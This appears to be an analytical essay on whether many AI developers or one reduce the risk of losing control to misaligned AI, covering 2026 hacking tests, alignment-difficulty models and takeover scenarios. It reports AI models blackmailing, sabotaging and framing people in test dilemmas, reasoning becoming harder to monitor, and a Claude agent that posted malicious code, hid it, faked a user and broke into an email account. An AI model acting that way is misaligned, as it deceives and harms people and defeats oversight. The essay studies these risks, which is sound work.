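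AI systems have become much better attackers in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the hardest one in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The institute hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had also gone through a security review.

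GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More importantly for containment, no security team was watching the network. The test measured how long the attack took, but not how long defenders would need to stop it. A security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out, or it might have taken more than five hours to notice it.

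The testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the best-protected targets may still have been secure, at least against GPT-6 Astra.

Defenders can use the same models to attack their own networks and fix what they find. But companies restrict hacking abilities to prevent misuse, and these restrictions can also stop defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July. In August OpenAI opened a program for approved security workers, which Axios described in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In tests of advanced security work, its specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber model answered 95% of requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary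 GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the version offered to the program's lower tier. Most of the benefit therefore goes to upper-tier defenders, who can use the specialized model. Giving defenders a head start this way depends on a company controlling who gets a model, so it is harder to arrange when developers release weights to everyone.

Finding software flaws protects people only if someone then fixes them. If AI doubles the number of known flaws and attackers keep exploiting the same share, they will exploit twice as many. Better AI will help defenders much less if people can't check and install fixes as fast as it finds flaws.

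### Beyond computers

These results come from cybersecurity, and the AI Security Institute warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other AI abilities. Software is unusually easy to defend in some ways. A developer can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, and a company can restore lost files from a backup. Responding to a pandemic is harder because a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before anyone can receive it, and it can't bring back people who have already died. Persuasion may be harder still to defend against, since there is no quick, reliable way to stop people from believing a convincing lie.

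In other ways computers are easier to attack. An AI can try thousands of break-ins using few resources and see immediately which ones worked. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and people or machines to handle them, and each experiment takes time and may leave evidence. Robots could replace some of the human help, but they couldn't make the biological processes run faster. So an AI's success at hacking doesn't show that it could make a pathogen, and a strong defense against hacking wouldn't stop a biological attack.

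A misaligned AI could also choose where to attack. If it attacked in four fields, and defenders had an independent 90% chance of stopping it in each, they would have only a 66% chance of stopping it in all four. If it could tell which defense was weakest, it could attack only that one.

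## How the answer changes with the difficulty of alignment

Defenders can contain a misaligned AI only if enough other systems are trustworthy, and how many are trustworthy will depend on how hard alignment is. Two people who agree about racing, shared faults, collusion and the offense-defense balance could still disagree about decentralized development because one expects most developers to succeed at alignment and the other expects most to fail.

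### When the majority decides

Suppose five developers each build one AI system. The systems are equally strong, each is aligned or misaligned independently of the others, and the aligned ones always side with people. People lose control only if at least three of the five are misaligned. This rule is much more favorable to decentralization than the urn argument, in which one misaligned AI was enough for people to lose control.

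If p is the probability that any one system is misaligned, the risk of losing control is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five systems are misaligned. With a single system, the risk is p.

| Chance that each system is misaligned | Risk with 1 system | Risk with 5 systems | Risk with 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.12% | under 0.0001% |
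| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |

If each system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, five systems are about 40 times safer than one. At 40% they are only slightly safer, and at 60% they are more dangerous. Adding systems lowers the risk when the chance is below 50% and raises it when the chance is above 50%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the same thing about juries in the eighteenth century. A large jury that decides by majority is almost always right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong if each is more likely to be wrong.

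The turning point is lower where attack is easier than defense, because two misaligned systems might then be able to defeat the other three. In that case, five systems would be safer than one only if p were below about 13%. If p is 20%, five systems are therefore safer under the majority rule, but one system is safer if two misaligned systems are enough to defeat the rest.

If all the systems succeed or fail together, their number makes no difference, whatever p is. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has a similar effect, because alignment is equally hard for all the developers. Suppose there is an even chance that it is fairly easy, so that p is 5%, or hard, so that p is 60%. With five systems, the risk is halfway between 0.12% and 68%, or 34%, which is slightly worse than the 32.5% risk from a single system. Putting the average p of 32.5% into the formula would wrongly give a risk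 of 20%. People who are very unsure how hard alignment is should expect much less protection from having many systems than the formula suggests.

### If alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, nearly every AI will do what its owner wants, and the main danger is what the owners want. A small group with the only powerful AI could use it to seize a government. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) points out that human officials may leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sends them after its political opponents, while AI systems might not.

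Davidson and Hadshar come closest to this case. They estimate the risk of misalignment at below 10% and worry more about a coup or a permanent dictatorship. They think a government could try to restrain a single project, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But the project's leaders could drop these rules once they had enough power, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive. A single project could also more easily give its AI "secret loyalties", hidden biases toward a few people's interests, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them.

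One proposal to keep any developer from pulling far ahead is for governments to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. If alignment is easy, this keeps power balanced with little downside. If it is hard, the same policy gives more developers a strong starting point for building a misaligned AI.

Even a low estimate of misalignment risk doesn't settle the question. If each developer has a 10% chance of building a misaligned AI, the risk with five developers is 0.9% under the majority rule but 41% if one misaligned AI is enough. Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion therefore also depends on their hope that aligned systems would protect people from misaligned ones. They accept that the danger of an AI takeover might outweigh the danger of concentrated power, though they doubt it and haven't modelled the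 trade-off.

### If alignment is possible but costly

Perhaps any competent developer could align its AI by spending enough extra time and computing power. Suppose this work reduces a developer's chance of building a misaligned AI from 50% to 5%. The Armstrong model shows why developers in a close race might still skip this work.

If one misaligned AI is enough for a catastrophe, the least careful developer matters most. One careless developer among five raises the overall risk from 23% to 59%. Under the majority rule, one careless developer raises the risk only from 0.12% to 0.7%, but the risk reaches 16% if three of the five are careless and 50% if all of them are. One developer's haste is therefore dangerous under the majority rule mainly because it may push the others to hurry too.

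The harder alignment is, the less racing it also takes to cancel the benefit of having several developers. If a single careful project would face a 5% risk, competition would have to raise each developer's risk to about 19% before five developers were as dangerous as that one project. If the careful project would face a 40% risk, an increase to just under 45% would be enough.

Boaz Barak's position fits this case fairly well. Barak thinks developers can reduce misalignment as AI becomes more capable, and calls this "a matter of execution and investment rather than new discoveries". He is wary of limiting the number of developers, even if that would keep competition from discouraging the investment, because of the power it would give the few who remained. He prefers narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. His position makes sense if regulators can tell whether a developer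 has done the necessary work, because they could then require it of everyone without closing any company. Such a requirement is much harder to enforce if careless alignment work looks the same as careful work until something goes badly wrong.

### If nobody can do it

If no developer can align a very powerful AI, p is close to 100%, and a single project will fail just as five would. Merging the projects helps only if the merged project then slows down or stops.

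Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, hold roughly this view. In their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would be able to destroy humanity and would almost certainly want something that destroyed us as a side effect. According to The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they think the AI could destroy humanity without hating anyone. It might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, produce too much waste heat, or remove people to stop them from building a rival AI. They consider all existing plans for preventing this hopeless and want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

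Such a ban conflicts with a national project to build superintelligence first as much as it does with decentralized development. People who reject decentralization because they fear misaligned AI therefore disagree about what to do instead. Some would trust a careful project to build superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't trust anyone to build it.

The reviewer agrees that people couldn't contain an AI that was far better than they were at planning, and compares people who tried to children scheming to trick a parent. But the reviewer finds two other assumptions poorly defended. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without having long-term goals of its own. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for clearer warning signs. Yudkowsky's answer to people who want more evidence is that a plane with a 50% chance of crashing should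 be grounded before engineers test it. The reviewer also thinks it's outrageous that companies are trying to build superintelligence, but doubts that the world would give up the promised benefits without proof that the danger was close.

One can support slowing down without believing that alignment will always be impossible. Suppose a delay gave researchers time to reduce p from 60% to 40%. The risk from a single system would fall by 20 percentage points, but the risk from five systems under the majority rule would fall by 36 points, from 68% to 32%. When p is near the turning point, progress on alignment reduces risk more with many developers than with one.

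Barak thinks the best reason for a pause is to allow time for alignment research, but warns that the details of a pause could defeat that purpose. If companies had to stop training new models but could go on selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. They might also disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Inspections strict enough to catch this could concentrate power, and a pause could keep today's leading companies ahead, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. He still considers a verified pause an option and wants researchers to work out how to verify one.

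### What training has achieved so far

The best recent evidence for optimism comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour that had led Claude models to blackmail people in simulations. They tested models in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

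The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but it still gave in 15% of the time. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. Training on conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither was aimed at the tests.

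Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits covering other kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer in a hurry could therefore make its AI look safe without making it much safer, and its customers and rivals might not notice.

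The successful methods were cheap, and other developers can copy them because Anthropic published them. That should ease the pressure to skip alignment work. The work may also be getting cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each attempt involved training a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their progress on public tests for each failure, and nobody has such a test for a hidden aim that appears only once an AI is powerful enough to act on it.

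Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, that they can't rule out dangerous behaviour their tests miss, and that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They had applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That should include Opus 4.7, one of the models that entered a real company's systems during a security test.

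By December, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, found that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious training also carried over badly and the researchers had to search for something better. Together, the two sources suggest that training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on it.

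Lindsey also reports that checking the results is becoming harder. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, finding no bad intentions in a model's written reasoning will be weaker evidence that it has none. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

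None of this measures how hard it will be to align an AI much more capable than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If forced to choose, evhub would probably have picked the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, but was still very worried about future models. People who disagree about how hard alignment is largely disagree about whether success with today's models will last.

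### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that no one, not even the US president, could stop them any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. He also said that the past three to six months had looked roughly as he would expect "shortly before something really bad would happen" (Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

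In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply a risk of roughly 30% once somebody builds it. That 30% can't be used as p in the majority formula, because it is the risk from a whole industry in which several developers are already racing, not the risk one careful project would face.

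In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution while their abilities are improving rapidly. He also wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a company that saw its AI going wrong might be unable to stop safely, because somebody else could steal the AI and carry on.

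Christiano's warning is a judgement, not a measurement, though he has worked on alignment for years and now has a close view of one of the leading companies. Much of the warning concerns how fast AI will improve, so a person could accept his view of alignment and still expect developers to have ten years to work on it.

### Power-seeking by default

Davidson remarked in late 2024 that there was almost no evidence that AI seeks power by default. Models have since misbehaved in many ways that nobody trained them to, but it remains uncertain whether they did so to gain power.

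Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like that in the blackmail cases. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model working on its own with tools such as email. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be expected to act, partly because it had been trained on science fiction. Models misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. So the bad behaviour did appear by default in situations the safety training didn't cover, but playing a villain in a story isn't the same as having a lasting desire for power.

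Christiano described in Toronto a test by the UK AI Security Institute that is harder to dismiss as fiction because the model was on the live internet. Field recounts that a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done. It also created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email. Theorists have long predicted that AI would seek power as a means to other ends, since access and influence help with almost any task. The agent did this on a small scale, though only to finish the task it had been given.

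Barak calls this pattern "bounded misalignment". A model may misread its instructions, cheat, or ignore limits that any sensible person would respect, but it doesn't secretly work toward an unrelated goal of its own. This is his impression of current models, and he admits that it could change as they become more capable. If he is right, one AI can monitor another, because a model told to find faults will try to find them and won't join the other model in a hidden plan. Companies could even use monitors that are stronger than the models they watch.

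The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't told to act as monitors, so the incident doesn't refute his point, but it shows that AI systems with no secret long-term goal can still work together against people's wishes. Davidson's claim is therefore out of date if it means that models deceive people or seize access only when somebody trains them to. It still holds up fairly well if it means that nobody has shown that models want power for its own sake or over the long term.

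### Whether alignment would last

So far p has described AI systems when developers first build them, but it could change afterwards. Barak treats AI that helps build its successors as a continuous process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks, since it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. Suppose p starts at 5% and changes by a tenth of its value with each generation. After 20 generations it will be about 0.6% if it shrinks and about 34% if it grows. If it keeps growing, it will pass one half a few generations later, and having many systems will then be a disadvantage.

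Competition could make alignment harder. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that evolution can act on any population, living or not, whose members vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less depending on those traits. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Companies and armies would copy the systems that gave them an advantage, and these might be the ones that deceived rivals, gathered power or ignored moral limits that would have held them back. Decentralized development would supply much of the variation, so the diversity that makes AI systems better checks on one another would also give selection more variants to act on.

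The speed of this process depends on how fast the AI economy grows. Suppose that systems devoted to people hold 90% of all AI resources and spend a tenth of their income on human welfare, while selfish systems hold the rest and reinvest everything. If full reinvestment produces growth of 20% a year, the selfish systems will take about 130 years to catch up. If it doubles their resources every year, they will take about 43. They would catch up sooner if the devoted systems had to spend a larger share of their income on people, or if the selfish systems could seize the devoted systems' resources.

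But selection doesn't have to favour selfishness. People have bred dogs to be friendly for thousands of years by choosing which ones had puppies, and customers, courts and regulators could likewise choose which AI systems spread. A government could also tax every AI system equally to pay for human welfare, so that systems that cared about people would be at no disadvantage. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument suggests that aligned systems could also save and invest as much as selfish ones and spend the proceeds on people later. All of these require people to keep enough control to choose which systems spread, collect the tax, or eventually receive what the aligned systems saved.

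*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how people could lose control without any AI staging a takeover, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, leaders can ignore everyone else. Each step in this direction may look sensible, since a company that keeps slower human managers loses business and a country that keeps slower human officials falls behind. The losses could also reinforce one another, because people with less money have less political influence, and people with less influence find it harder to protect their income.

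Barak is more confident that voters would resist. He writes that a permanent division between a rich few and everybody else isn't tenable as long as democracy survives, because American voters are already united across party lines in fearing and disliking AI. Giving legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own would help them watch the government. But he warns that lawmakers and judges have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive branch, and that a few people with better models could gain a large political advantage. His answer therefore works best if voters act while governments still need their labour and taxes.

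A single AI project would end competition between developers but wouldn't solve this problem. A government that owned the only advanced AI would need its citizens even less, and they would have no other developer to turn to.
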